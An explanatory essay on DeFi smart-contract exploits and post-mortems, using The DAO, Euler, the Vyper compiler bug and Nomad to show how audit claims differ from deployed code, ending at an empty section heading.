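# What DeFi exploit post-mortems show about gaps between stated guarantees and deployed system behavior

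## Smart contracts, audits and public post-mortems

Decentralized finance (DeFi) offers financial services, such as trading, lending and asset transfers, through public programs on a blockchain. A blockchain is a database that many computers maintain jointly, under rules that let users add transactions but not change or delete old ones. DeFi users send their money to a smart contract instead of relying on a bank to keep it. A smart contract is a program that holds assets and releases them when its code allows. A protocol is a set of smart contracts, with the people and services around them, that offers one financial service.

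Protocol makers and the reviewers they hire make public promises about safety. They may state that every loan has enough collateral behind it, or that only the depositor can withdraw a deposit. Such a promise is a guarantee, and a guarantee together with the evidence for it is an assurance claim. Thieves have often tested these claims. In the survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) counted losses of at least $3.24 billion in the four years to April 2022. After a theft, somebody usually publishes a post-mortem, an account of the cause, timeline and losses, which readers can compare with the code and with what the reviewers wrote beforehand. AI developers now make similar safety claims about systems that outsiders can seldom inspect, which is one reason to study DeFi, where outsiders can inspect the code.

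### How a contract holds money, and how its makers can change it

The Ethereum blockchain held more than half of the money in DeFi when *SoK* (Gogol, Killer and colleagues, 2024), another survey of that type, mapped the field. An Ethereum smart contract is an account with a balance, much like a user's account, except that no user controls it. The ethereum.org guide *Introduction to smart contracts* illustrates this with a toy vending machine for cupcakes. The machine's data is a table of how many cupcakes each address owns. One function refills the stock after checking that the caller owns the machine. Another sells to anyone after checking that the buyer has sent at least one ether (Ethereum's currency) per cupcake and that enough cupcakes remain. If a check fails, the transaction fails and the table does not change.

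Real tokens work in much the same way. A contract keeps a table of balances, and owning the token means having an entry in that table. The safety of a deposit therefore depends on a few checks in the code. If the programmer had forgotten the owner check, anybody could refill the machine, and the network would run the faulty version just as exactly as the correct one.

After developers deploy a contract, nobody can edit the code at that address. This reassures users who have read the code, because the developers cannot quietly rewrite it. But the developers also cannot patch any flaws they find, and assets stolen from contracts are mostly irrecoverable, according to *Smart contract security*, another ethereum.org guide.

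To change a service's rules after deployment, developers use an upgradeable proxy, which splits the service into two contracts. *Upgrading smart contracts* describes the mechanism. Users interact with the proxy, which stores balances and other data, along with the address of a logic contract that contains the rules. When a user calls the proxy, it runs the code at that address on its own data. To upgrade the service, the developers deploy a new logic contract and replace the stored address with the new one. The code of the proxy and the old logic contract remains on the chain unaltered. Users still send money to the same address as before, but the new contract's rules now govern it.

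Developers can let a single account, a group of signers or a vote of token holders overwrite the address, according to OpenZeppelin's *Proxy Upgrade Pattern*, documentation from a supplier of widely used contract code. Some protocols add a timelock, a compulsory delay between approving a change and executing it, so that users who dislike the change can leave first. The delay also holds up urgent repairs. Other protocols, such as the exchange Uniswap, do not allow upgrades.

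*Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) found that upgradeable proxies made up 3% of a set of 44 million contracts, and *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) identified 83,085 contracts on Ethereum and BSC, another blockchain, that their makers had upgraded. Both figures count contracts without weighting them by the money they hold, so upgradeable contracts could hold a large share of the money despite being a small share of the contracts.

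### The services built from contracts

A lending protocol pools depositors' tokens and lends them to anyone who posts collateral worth more than the loan. A borrower might lock up $150 of ether to borrow $100 of a stablecoin, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. If ether's price falls until the collateral is worth too little relative to the debt, the contract lets an outsider repay the debt in exchange for collateral, which is called liquidation. The rule that no account may owe more than its collateral covers is an invariant, a condition that must hold after every operation. The contract needs the collateral's price to apply this rule, as *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) describes.

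An exchange pool holds reserves of two tokens, and people trade against those reserves instead of with another trader. In the classic design, which Uniswap documents, the price follows from the formula x · y = k, where x and y are the pool's reserves and k stays fixed during a trade. If a pool holds 100 of token A and 100 of token B, k is 10,000. Without fees, a trader who pays in 25 A raises that reserve to 125. The other reserve must then fall to 10,000 / 125 = 80, so the trader receives 20 B. The next person to buy B gets a worse rate. A large enough trade therefore moves the price inside the pool, regardless of the token's price elsewhere. The people who supplied the reserves hold share tokens, and whoever owns a tenth of the shares can redeem them for a tenth of each reserve.

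Transactions on these blockchains are atomic: either all of a transaction's steps take effect or none does. This makes flash loans possible, in which a lender provides any sum without collateral on condition that the borrower repays it before the same transaction ends. If the borrower does not repay, the whole transaction fails, and the loan is reversed with it. *SecPLF* (2024) lists arbitrage and collateral swaps among the ordinary uses. Flash loans complicate a reviewer's work because they let people who own almost nothing attempt a manipulation that needs a hundred million dollars for the length of one transaction.

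Contracts cannot look up facts outside their own blockchain, because every computer in the network must be able to repeat a calculation and get the same answer. An oracle is a service or contract that brings in outside data, usually prices. That data can be false, out of date or missing. Protocols often average a price over a period, which reduces the effect of sudden spikes but makes the price less current. The Enterprise Ethereum Alliance's *EEA EthTrust Security Levels Specification Version 3*, an industry standard for contract reviews, discusses this trade-off.

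A bridge joins two blockchains that cannot directly check each other's records. *Attack Patterns in Cross-chain Bridges* (Samiha, Rahman and Mukta, 2026) explains the common lock-and-mint design, in which a user locks tokens in a contract on the first chain. Relayers, programs running outside both chains, carry evidence of the deposit to the second chain, where another contract checks it and mints wrapped tokens that represent the locked ones. On the return trip, the user destroys the wrapped tokens and the bridge releases the originals. The design depends on the bridge minting or releasing tokens only when a genuine matching action has occurred on the other chain.

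When people keep some power over a protocol, they often share it through a multisig, an account that can execute a transaction only when N of its M key holders sign. Three of five and four of seven are common thresholds. A four-of-seven account remains usable if three keys are lost, and a thief would need four keys to control it. This protection depends on the keys being held separately and on the signers understanding what they sign.

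### What each kind of check can conclude

An audit is a time-limited expert review of named code at a specific version, identified by its commit, the label that a version-control system gives to each saved state of the code. The audit's scope is the code, version and system parts that the reviewers examine, along with the stated exclusions. The reviewers read the code and its documentation and deliver a list of findings graded by severity. A clean report supports little more than the conclusion that these reviewers, in the time they had, found no serious fault left in that code. Beyer (2026) points out in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* that a conventional audit does not cover the deployment environment, the custody of signing keys, the hosting of the website through which users reach the contract or the supply chain of outside software.

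The Enterprise Ethereum Alliance also acknowledges the limits of its certificate, in which a reviewer claims that the code is free of a defined list of known vulnerabilities. The claim holds only for stated versions of the Ethereum software that executes contracts, and certifying a proxy generally does not cover the logic contract behind it. Anyone may issue the certificate, since the Alliance does not license reviewers.

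Static analysis tools search code for known fault patterns without running it. They return warnings within seconds, according to *A guide to smart contract security tools*, though some warnings are false alarms. If a tool finds nothing, that rules out, at best, the patterns it has detectors for.

Fuzzing requires more from the user, who must supply a runnable contract and a property to test, such as that withdrawals never exceed deposits. The fuzzer then generates transactions to search for a sequence that breaks the property. If it finds one, the result is conclusive, because the developer can replay the sequence and watch the property fail. A run that finds nothing shows only that the property held for the inputs the fuzzer tried.

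In formal verification, software tries to prove that a mathematical model of the code satisfies a written property, called the specification, for all inputs. *Formal verification of smart contracts* gives a small example about addition. Computer integers have a fixed size, and in older versions of Solidity, Ethereum's main contract language, a sum past the maximum wrapped round to a small number. Suppose a function computes z = x + y and then aborts unless z ≥ x and z ≥ y. To return an overflowed sum, it would have to pass both checks even though z < x or z < y, which is impossible. This proves that the function never returns an overflowed sum for any x and y, which no amount of testing could establish.

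The proof does not establish whether the program should add those two numbers. If the specification omits the property that matters, the proof still succeeds, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the contract has no bugs. A model that misdescribes the code causes a similar problem. On complex code, the verification software can also run for hours without returning an answer.

Checking can also continue after launch through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws instead of exploiting them. A bounty covers only what those outsiders choose to examine. On Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, one of them found a bug that would have let an attacker create ether without limit, and received a large payout. A valid report proves that a fault exists, but a lack of reports is much harder to interpret because nobody knows how many people looked or how hard they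 tried.

Live monitoring checks transactions as they happen and raises an alert when, say, a single withdrawal exceeds a set size. The team, or an automatic rule, can then pause the contract if it has an emergency stop. Monitoring shows what is happening now but little about whether the code is sound. Defenders also need time to respond. Zhou and colleagues found that 103 of the attacks they studied, or 56%, did not run as one atomic transaction, which left a window for rescue. An attacker can also trigger an automatic response on purpose to shut a protocol down.

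### What the public record offers, and where it misleads

In most industries, an outsider who wants to know whether a safety claim was true on the day of a failure has to rely heavily on the company's account. Zhou and colleagues argue that DeFi gave security researchers their first broad, transparent and timestamped record of million-dollar incidents, one that the parties cannot later repudiate. The blockchain preserves the deployed program and each transaction that touched it, and many audit reports are public, with a date, a scope and a commit. A reader can therefore often establish what the reviewers examined, what was running at the time of the theft, and which condition failed. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) does this for incidents from the first half of 2026. For two protocols robbed within six months of a review, Makina Finance and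 Ekubo Protocol, it uses the code's hash, a digital fingerprint, to confirm exactly what the reviewers had seen.

The public record is incomplete. The blockchain stores compiled code, which is hard to read unless the developers also publish the source. Gattermayer and colleagues collected 135 incidents and found an earlier public audit for 68 and none for 35. They could not determine whether one existed for the other 32. The largest gap concerns people and office computers, because a blockchain records what a stolen key signed but not how the thief got the key, and readers depend on the victim to explain that. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) warns that public reports may understate organizational failures for legal, reputational or regulatory reasons.

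Losses from DeFi exploits are measured in money, which makes incidents comparable and settles most arguments over whether a failure mattered, but the figures are less reliable than they look. In April 2026 an attacker minted about one billion bridged tokens through the Hyperbridge bridge, and Samiha and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.5 million for the realised loss. Beyer had to drop or correct entries that recorded the total sum a protocol held, or the market value of its token, as the loss.

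More fundamentally, the record covers failures and omits the protocols that survived. About half of the incidents in the 2026 dataset hit projects with a known audit. Interpreting that figure requires knowing what share of all comparable protocols had been audited, which the dataset does not include. If the share was nine in ten, audited projects were hit less often than unaudited ones, but if it was two in ten, they were hit more often. Gattermayer and colleagues accordingly state that their data cannot measure how effective audits are. Survival does not prove that a contract is sound, either. Perez and Livshits, in work that Beyer cites, found that attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of 23,327 contracts that analysis tools had flagged as vulnerable. Post-mortems are therefore strong evidence of how a particular guarantee failed, since one well-documented case is enough, but weak evidence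 of how often guarantees fail.

Early accounts deserve particular caution because a team under attack has to tell its users something before it has traced the cause. The trackers that collect these statements differ on root causes and even on what counts as one incident. The better studies report their uncertainty. Samiha and colleagues record a level of evidence for each case, and Gattermayer and colleagues mark 13 of their 135 incidents as likely rather than confirmed.

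Much of the analysis comes from security firms, some of which audited the victim and many of which sell audits. An auditor has an interest in finding that the fault lay outside the scope of its audit. Two of the three people behind the 2026 dataset work for ack3, which sells security reviews that, by its own description, extend beyond the scoped code. Their main finding is that most of the losses at audited projects arose outside the audited scope. They disclose the connection and that only one person coded each incident. Beyer works for the audit firm Oak Security and does not name the 22 firms whose findings the study pools, so readers cannot compare the firms' records. None of this makes the findings wrong. The 2026 dataset is public, and a reader who doubts that a given theft fell outside an audit's scope can check the audit report.

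## Writing a guarantee as a statement that can be checked

To compare a guarantee with the public record, a reader has to know what would count as breaking it. "Audited" and "funds are safe" don't specify this. Either phrase becomes testable once it is accompanied by the property, the artifact and version, the system boundary, the assumptions, the method of checking and the date. A guarantee that omits any of these can mislead readers even if it is true.

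A guarantee can be checked only if it names a property, such as that depositors can always withdraw their money, and the artifact and version it covers. Suppose a lending protocol announces only that auditors have cleared it. Because the announcement names no property, users may think the audit covered withdrawals when the auditors only looked for arithmetic errors. The artifact and version identify the code, ideally by its commit and the address where it runs. Without them, the team can truthfully cite last year's review while running code the reviewers never saw.

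The system boundary separates the parts the reviewers examined from everything else. A team can correctly report that nobody has broken its contracts while thieves rob its users by another route. Gattermayer and colleagues catalogued a 2026 incident in which thieves robbed users of the prediction market Polymarket through a third-party script on its website. Assumptions are the conditions the reviewers took for granted. For example, "every loan has enough collateral" may hold only at the prices the oracle reports. If those prices are wrong, lenders can lose money while the contract's own figures still balance.

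A guarantee is easier to check if it states how and when the system was assessed. "Verified" can refer to a mathematical proof or only to a website's confirmation that the published source code matches the deployed program, and "no known vulnerabilities" can stop being true as soon as someone finds one.

### The DAO and the authority of code

The DAO was an investment fund that ran on Ethereum in 2016 with no company behind it. Members sent ether to a smart contract in exchange for tokens, which they used to vote on which projects to fund. They could also leave and withdraw their money. *The Limits of Code Deference* (Hinkes, 2021) reports that the fund raised about $150 million.

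In early June the programmer Peter Vessenes publicized a common fault in which contracts paid out money before updating their own records. On 12 June, as Gerard recounts in *The DAO*, Stephan Tual of Slock.it, which developed the code, declared "No DAO funds at risk" from this bug. This one-line claim left out the version of the code and how anyone had checked it. Five days later somebody used the bug to take about $50 million.

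The DAO's published terms gave the code complete authority. According to the terms quoted in Bitcoin Magazine's *A Legal Analysis of the DAO Exploit and Possible Investor Rights* (2016), the terms of the token sale were those in the program at a stated Ethereum address, any English description was merely educational, and "The DAO's code controls" if the two conflicted. Another clause named the code in Slock.it's public repository as the sole source of the terms. Members therefore had two possible binding versions of the code and no assurance that they were identical.

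The same terms warned that "weaknesses or bugs" in the software could cost members their money. A program that defines its own correct behavior cannot have a bug, so the warning makes sense only if there is some standard outside the code.

The theft turned this inconsistency into a practical dilemma. If the code was the whole agreement, whoever withdrew the $50 million did only what the agreement allowed. Porter Wright's *Avoiding smart contract conflicts despite ambiguity* points out that acting within a contract's express terms is usually called "performance". On this view there can be no gap between guarantee and behavior, but the guarantee is also worthless, because even a broken program does what its code does. If members did have a right to their money, it came from an intention that the terms had expressly ranked below the code.

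Two days after the theft, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin defined theft or loss from a smart contract as a difference between implementation and intent, in a post for the Ethereum Foundation (2016). If the two coincide, he wrote, a supposed theft is really a donation. But it is hard to establish afterwards what thousands of people intended. Members could join The DAO without reading its code, and Hinkes notes that they used software interfaces that hid the code.

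Most Ethereum users still agreed that the withdrawal was not what The DAO was for. On 20 July 2016 they adopted a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that splits the chain in two if some users refuse it. The new rules returned the ether, and most members got their money back.

A minority did refuse, and their unaltered chain became known as Ethereum Classic. That August, they complained in the *ETC Declaration of Independence* that the fork's backers had rushed it and relied on an "unrepresentative" vote. Figures in PrivacyTools' *Ethereum Classic* support the complaint about the vote, showing that holders of only 5.5% of all ether took part. But users' later choice of chain was a broader test, and a large majority chose the fork.

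The minority objected mainly on principle. Ethereum Classic's supporters conceded that rescuing the members "felt right", but argued that it violated immutability (nobody can rewrite the record) and fungibility (every coin is as good as any other). Arvicco (2016), in *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice*, denied that this position favored thieves, arguing that "code is law" means that transactions on the chain are final and has nothing to do with contract or criminal law. A person could therefore believe that The DAO had failed its members and still oppose altering the ledger to help them.

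If The DAO's makers had written down the property it was meant to guarantee, the two camps could have settled whether it had failed, even if they disagreed about the remedy. Hinkes suggests that an injured member might have argued in court that The DAO was supposed to return only the ether each user had contributed. By that standard, the withdrawals of 17 June were a breach, regardless of what authority the code had.

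The fork also exposed an assumption behind the terms, which located the code on "the Ethereum blockchain". Grimmelmann (2019) observes in *All smart contracts are ambiguous* that two chains fitted that description after July 2016. The theft stood on one of them, while users had undone it on the other. Grimmelmann quotes the legal scholar Adam Kolber, who argues that anyone who agreed to follow the code in a broad sense had also agreed to the possibility of a fork. That reading would bring the network's own rules, and the people who can change them, inside the system boundary. Few members probably read the terms that way, but their money did depend on those rules and people.

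Some later organizations wrote the exceptions into their agreements. Members of MetaCartel Ventures, an investment fund registered as a company in Delaware, accept a policy of "code is law, except", under which the contract's results are final unless the code malfunctions in specified ways. If it does, the fund freezes the disputed property and the members vote on what to do. Hinkes doubts that any such clause can reliably keep a dispute out of court, but the policy defines in advance which results count as errors, which The DAO's terms did not do.

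### A worked example: the Euler Vault Kit

An audit report usually contains most of the six parts, but they may not appear near the headline conclusion. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Euler Vault Kit Smart Contracts* (2024) is a careful example. Euler is a lending protocol that suffered a large theft in 2023, and its Vault Kit lets anyone create a lending vault with a chosen asset and price oracle. In the summary, ChainSecurity finds that the code "provides a high level of security", and readers need the pages on scope, trust and limitations to see what that phrase covers.

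| Part | What ChainSecurity states |
|---|---|
| Property | The reviewers assessed whether the code follows its specifications. They rate security as high for solvency, access control, continued operation, functional correctness and arithmetic precision. |
| Artifact and version | About 60 named source files, at two commits received on 22 April and 13 June 2024 |
| System boundary | Excludes all other contracts in the repository, the tests, the deployment scripts and third-party infrastructure |
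| Assumptions | Users can trust each vault's governor and Euler's upgrade administrator; outside code meets its specification; collateral tokens are compatible with the vaults |
| Method | Expert assessment of the source code, within a time limit that the client set |
| Date | 18 June 2024 |

The full claim is that the reviewers, in limited time and under those assumptions, found no critical or high-severity fault in the listed files. One medium-severity and five low-severity issues remained open when they reported. This is useful evidence, but the claim is much narrower than "Euler is audited".

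ChainSecurity's report does not establish that any particular vault is safe. A vault's governor can change which collateral it accepts and can install rules that stop specific users from redeeming their shares. ChainSecurity therefore states that users must fully trust the governor, and leaves them to find out whether a given governor deserves that trust. The scope covers the interface through which a vault requests prices, but not the services that supply them. Even the high rating for solvency relies on code outside the listed files, because a separate program, the Ethereum Vault Connector, triggers the check that a borrower still has enough collateral.

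The report also does not establish that the code now running is the code the reviewers read. Gattermayer and colleagues recommend that audit reports identify repositories, commits, deployed addresses, exclusions, privileged roles and dependencies. ChainSecurity's scope covers nearly all of these but gives no deployed addresses.

The number of findings in ChainSecurity's review of Euler is also a poor measure of how many faults the code had. Other auditors were working at the same time, and ChainSecurity's reviewers learned of some issues before finding them on their own. They left those issues out and say they cannot tell whether they would have caught them.

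One finding shows how a fix can turn a fault into an assumption. Liquidators receive the borrower's collateral at a discount of 1 − h, where h is the collateral's value times the vault's loan-to-value limit, divided by the debt. In the reviewers' example, the borrower owes 80, the collateral is worth 85 and the limit is 80%, so h is 0.8 × 85 / 80 = 0.85 and the discount is 15%. A single liquidation would earn the liquidator 12.75 and leave the vault with 7.75 of unbacked debt. If the liquidation were split in two, the first part would lower h and so raise the discount for the second. The liquidator would then earn 14.875, and the unbacked debt would be 9.875.

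The first version capped the discount at 20%, and the problem could arise in any vault with a limit above 64%. Euler replaced the fixed cap with one that each governor sets. ChainSecurity marked the issue "Code Corrected" and added that choosing a suitable cap is the governor's responsibility. In a vault with a 90% limit, splitting becomes profitable at a discount of about 5%, so a governor who set the cap at 20% would bring the problem back even with the corrected code. A depositor who read only the tally of findings would not know to check the cap.

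Disclaimers are standard, but some are more informative than others. The DAO's promoters offered its tokens "as is" and without warranties of any kind, which covers every possible failure and so identifies none in particular. ChainSecurity warns that even an assessment that finds nothing "is not a guarantee of a secure system" and that major failures can remain undetected. These general warnings are no more informative, since no event could contradict them. ChainSecurity's specific exclusions are much more useful, because a reader who learns that the reviewers did not examine the deployment scripts knows to check them.

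### Attempts to standardize the claim

A firm that claims a "high level of security" can decide for itself what the phrase means. The Enterprise Ethereum Alliance's EthTrust specification is meant to prevent this by setting out requirements in advance, at three levels. Automated tools can check most of the requirements at level S. Level M adds checks that need a human reviewer's judgment. At level Q, the reviewer must also check that the code does what its documentation describes.

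Two auditors who certify the same code at level M are thus making the same claim, so they can be compared. Level Q comes closest to solving The DAO's problem, because developers must write down what they intend the code to do before anyone can certify it against that description. As with a formal proof, code that matches a mistaken description would still pass. Gattermayer and colleagues cited the 2025 edition, version 3, in August 2026.

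The *DAO Model Law*, a template for legislation on organizations like The DAO, defines "Quality Assurance" by reference to a professional audit with a public report and no significant risks remaining, together with a public bug bounty. The definition also refers to formal verification, which must apply directly to the bytecode, the compiled program that the blockchain runs. A review of source code, by contrast, leaves open whether the compiled program matches the source.

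ERC-7512, a proposed convention for Ethereum applications, would record audits on the blockchain itself. Each record would contain the chain, the deployed contract, the time, a link to the report and the report's hash. This would supply the deployed address that ChainSecurity's scope lacks, and other software could look it up automatically. But the property, boundary and assumptions would remain in the linked report, so an application that checked only whether a record existed would again reduce an audit to yes or no. The proposal dates from 2023, and Gattermayer and colleagues report that it was still a draft in August 2026. Jan Kalivoda, who co-wrote the proposal, also worked on the 2026 incident dataset.

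Even a mathematical proof needs all six parts. Iskander (2026), in *Tridirectional Discriminating-Power Formal Verification of Smart Contract Reentrancy Defense*, proved thirteen theorems about reentrancy, the class of fault that emptied The DAO, and about a widely used guard against it. Software checked every step, and Iskander names the tagged version of the proof files so that others can repeat the check. The full title includes the phrase "Against Production-Deployed Solidity Source", but the theorems are about a mathematical model of that source, and Iskander lists the model's faithfulness to the real language as an assumption. A reader who relied on the title alone would think Iskander had proved that the theorems apply to the running code.

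## Comparing the reviewed code with the code that runs

Auditors review a specific commit, which can differ from the code running at the address where users send their money. Developers may edit the source after the review, a compiler translates it into bytecode, somebody deploys the bytecode with a set of starting values, and a proxy may later switch users to different code. A guarantee about the reviewed source applies to the live system only if it still holds after all of these steps. Once readers know what is guaranteed, the next task is to trace these steps. On a public blockchain, outsiders can do much of this without permission.

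### Matching published source to bytecode

A reader first needs to know which source code produced the bytecode on the blockchain. Block explorers (websites for browsing a blockchain) and public archives such as Sourcify can check this. Developers submit their source code with the compiler version and settings, and the service recompiles it and compares the output with the bytecode stored at the contract's address. The same inputs should always produce the same bytecode, so if they match, the published source very probably describes the live program accurately. Explorers then label the contract "verified".

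Matches between published source code and deployed bytecode vary in strictness. The Solidity compiler normally appends a fingerprint of the source files, including comments, to the bytecode. If the instructions and the fingerprint both match, the published files are the ones the developers compiled. If only the fingerprint differs, somebody may have changed a comment or a variable's name, but the instructions are the same. The verification service must also allow for values that the developers set at deployment, because these can differ between two copies of the same program.

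None of this shows that an auditor read the source. To establish that, the reader has to compare the published source with the commit in the audit report. Some reports make this easy. ChainSecurity's *Euler*, a 2025 report on the exchange EulerSwap, lists two commits and the compiler version, so anyone can compile the reviewed code and check whether it produces the live program. Tong's *You Could Have Found the Nomad Hack* calls the gap between audited and deployed code "audit drift" and presents a tool from the audit firm Zellic that measures it for large DeFi protocols. If auditors have read only a small share of the live code, the protocol deserves a closer look. Even a large share is less reassuring than it seems, because some lines matter far more than others, and the biggest theft in this section depended on one missing line.

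A match also doesn't show that the compiler works, since a faulty compiler will produce the same faulty bytes both times. It doesn't cover the contract's stored data, which includes many of the settings that determine who can withdraw what. If the contract is a proxy, the reader has to look up the stored address of the logic contract, match that contract too, and repeat both steps after every upgrade. The code in the repository can also be newer than the deployed code, as when the developers of the Wormhole bridge had written a fix but not yet deployed it.

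### Later changes: Euler Finance

Euler launched its first lending protocol in December 2021. Like other lenders, it depended on every account staying solvent. The developer anajuliabit's *euler-hack-poc*, a collection of test code from after the theft, states this invariant precisely: no action may leave an account with risk-adjusted liabilities greater than its risk-adjusted assets. The adjustment builds in a margin for price changes, for example by counting collateral at less than its market value.

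Euler's code enforced this rule in individual functions rather than in one central place. Stephens, who runs the audit firm Veridise, points out that the functions for depositing, withdrawing, minting, burning and transferring each ended by calling checkLiquidity, an internal check that cancels the transaction if the account has become unhealthy. Anyone who added a function had to remember to include the same call. If they forgot, the code would still compile and might well pass its tests.

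Under proposal eIP-14, Euler added a function, donateToReserves, that let users give some of their collateral to the protocol's reserves. The function reduced the donor's collateral but not their debt, and it never checked whether the remaining collateral covered the debt. Suppose an account had collateral counted at 100 and a debt of 90. The contract would refuse a withdrawal of 20, because it would leave 80 in collateral against the debt, but it allowed a donation of 20, which left the account in the same state.

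In Euler's own account, one of the founders says the team added the donation function while fixing an earlier bug. An outsider had reported through the bug bounty that the first person to deposit in a new, empty pool could lose the deposit to a thief, because the pool's internal exchange rate had no proper starting value. All of Euler's earlier auditors had missed this. The team's fix worked for new pools, but some existing pools needed another way to correct the rate, and donations provided one. Without this history, it is hard to see why a lender would want such a function, and after the theft some people speculated on social media that the developers had planted it as a back door. The repair put the whole protocol at risk, although the founder thinks the original bug would probably have caused minimal losses.

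The code had been audited, contrary to early rumors. The founder writes that Euler sent the change to its most recent auditor, which also insured the protocol and could have owed up to $10 million if anything went wrong. That auditor, Sherlock, accepted responsibility for missing the fault and agreed to pay a $4.5 million claim, according to Rekt News' *Euler Finance*. Omniscia, another of Euler's six auditors, stated that the function had not been in the scope of any of its audits, as CryptoPotato reported. Omniscia had an obvious interest in saying so, but Sherlock's admission supports its account. A user reassured by the number of auditors would therefore have overestimated how many had reviewed the function.

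The upgrade was live by July 2022. Nobody reported the bug over the next eight months, despite a standing offer of $1 million for critical bugs, and on 13 March 2023 a thief used it to take about $197 million. After three weeks of negotiation, users got back assets worth about $240 million, more than the value stolen because the price of ether had risen.

Stephens blames the way firms review upgrades. Clients typically ask them to examine the diff, the lines that have changed. Read on its own, donateToReserves looks harmless because it can hurt only the donor. Older code outside the diff made it dangerous. Euler let users borrow heavily against their own deposits, and it offered liquidators a discount that grew as an account's health worsened, up to 20%. Together, these features could make it profitable for users to push their own accounts into insolvency. A reviewer could examine the diff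 competently without ever reading the code for either feature.

Stephens considers it easy to find the missing check but hard to decide whether anyone could profit from its absence. That is true when grading the fault's severity, but a reviewer who had started from the invariant would not have needed to look for a profitable attack, because a single donation by an indebted user was enough to break the invariant. The sensible response would have been to add the check, whether or not anyone could think of an attack.

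### Compilation: the Vyper compiler

On 30 July 2023, thieves drained several pools on the exchange Curve that were written in Vyper, an alternative to Solidity. The pools' source code was correct, but the compiled programs did not do what it specified. Blockchain News' *Curve Finance and the Vyper Vulnerability* puts the losses at about $70 million, while the compiler team's post-mortem gives no total. Some of the money later came back.

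The property that failed was protection against reentrancy, the type of fault exploited in the attack on The DAO. When one contract calls another, it pauses until the other finishes. During the pause, the second contract can call back into the first, whose records may be out of date. Programmers can prevent this by updating the records before making the call, but sometimes the update depends on the call's result. In that case they use a lock, a flag in the contract's storage. A function protected by the lock does not run if the flag is already on. Otherwise, it turns the flag on when it starts and off when it finishes.

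Vyper has built-in locks. A programmer writes "nonreentrant" and a lock name above a function, and functions with the same lock name are supposed to share a flag. If the withdrawal and deposit functions share a name, nobody should be able to start a deposit while a withdrawal is in progress. In versions 0.2.15, 0.2.16 and 0.3.0, the compiler ignored the name and gave each function its own flag, so a withdrawal still blocked a second withdrawal but not a deposit. The Vyper team's post-mortem and the official vulnerability record, NVD's *CVE-2023-39363*, both identify these versions as affected.

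A repair introduced this fault too. The team was partway through rewriting the compiler, and two parts of the compiler were calculating storage positions by different rules. In version 0.2.14, a lock could be given the same position as an ordinary variable. A user noticed when tests for the Yearn vault, a well-known contract, began to fail because its withdrawal lock shared a position with its management fee. The team withdrew the release and moved all the position-setting into one routine, which was a sensible way to prevent further conflicts. But in doing so it dropped the lines that checked whether a lock's name already had a position.

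The compiler can print a table of where it has stored everything, but this table helped to hide the mistake. Each new entry for a lock name overwrote the previous one, so the table listed a single lock for each name, followed by unexplained gaps. When a developer corrected the positions for version 0.3.1, the note on the change described the problem as "not a semantic bug but an optimization bug", a matter of wasted space. The team also added its first test in which one locked function tries to call another with the same lock. It did not notify the projects that had already deployed contracts compiled with the faulty versions, and those contracts kept running for more than a year and a half.

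An auditor who read the source of an affected pool would have seen the locks in the right places and could reasonably have concluded that they worked. Checking that the source matched the bytecode would not have revealed the problem either, because the verification service would have recompiled the source with the same faulty compiler version. Somebody had to run the compiled program or read its bytecode to see the problem.

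The people investigating the theft did this. Chen's *Vyper hack timeline* recounts how a group of researchers decompiled one of the drained contracts, turning its bytecode back into something closer to source code. They saw that two functions with the same lock were checking different storage positions. They then wrote a contract with two trivial functions, compiled it and got the same result. It took just over two hours to get from the first suspicion to a list of vulnerable variants.

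Contracts built with these versions were not necessarily open to theft. The fault mattered if a function called untrusted code before it had finished updating its records and a second function relied on the same lock. The affected Curve pools met both conditions because they paid out ether, which hands control to the recipient.

### Starting values: Nomad

Nomad's bridge lost about $186 million on 1 August 2022. Its Replica contract checked whether messages from another blockchain, such as instructions to release tokens, were genuine. Programs outside the blockchain grouped messages into batches and posted a hash of each batch, called its "root". The contract kept a table of approved roots and was supposed to accept a message only after somebody had proved that it belonged to a batch with an approved root.

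The operators could approve one root in advance when they set up the contract, and they entered zero. BlockSec's *How Unchecked Mapping Makes $200,000,000 Losses of Nomad Bridge* (2022) compares two versions of the code that used the table of approved roots. In the older version, the contract marked each message that somebody had proved and refused any message without the mark. No genuine batch has a root of zero, so the zero entry did no harm in that version.

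The newer version of the contract stored the root itself instead of the mark, then checked whether that root was approved. Solidity returns zero for a table entry that nobody has filled in. An unproved message therefore appeared to have a root of zero, which was on the approved list, so the contract accepted it.

Published accounts of the Nomad theft disagree about where the mistake lies. *Bridge Misconfiguration Vulnerabilities* (Stephens) states that a routine upgrade in June 2022 set the trusted root to zero and that the validation code had no bug. *Hack Analysis* (gmhacker.eth) also blames the zero root but dates it to an upgrade on 21 April. Nomad's own post-mortem, as summarized in *The Nomad Bridge Hack* (Behnke, 2022), attributes the theft to a bug in the code of an upgrade on 21 June. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, later brought a complaint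 against Nomad's operator. Its *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc* describes an interaction between an existing entry and the 21 June code update.

The FTC's version agrees with BlockSec's comparison of the code and is probably right. It also explains why the fault was easy to miss. Before June, the settings contained a strange value that had no consequences, and the new code worked as long as nobody had approved zero. A reviewer who looked at only one of them would not have seen the unsafe combination, which existed only on the blockchain.

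According to Tong, the audit firm Quantstamp examined Nomad's bridge in June 2022 and says the faulty code was added after its audit began. Tong compared the live source file for the Replica contract with the audited version and found that only 18.6% of the live code had been audited. The FTC alleges that Nomad introduced the new code in response to a security audit. If so, Nomad's bug, like Euler's and Vyper's, was introduced by a fix. One possible reason is that reviewers naturally check whether a fix solves the reported problem, but may not check what else it could affect.

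Nomad's marketing called the bridge "security-first", and a company account quoted the chief executive as saying "We're secure... period". The FTC contrasts these claims with internal messages in which the same executive described the product as "a protocol that may have bugs / issues". An engineer had warned months earlier that the rush to deploy was taking time away from testing. Bloomberg Government's *Blockchain Firm Agrees to Pay Victims of Hack in FTC Settlement* (2025) reports that the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

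### A skipped setup step: Veil Cash and FOOMCASH

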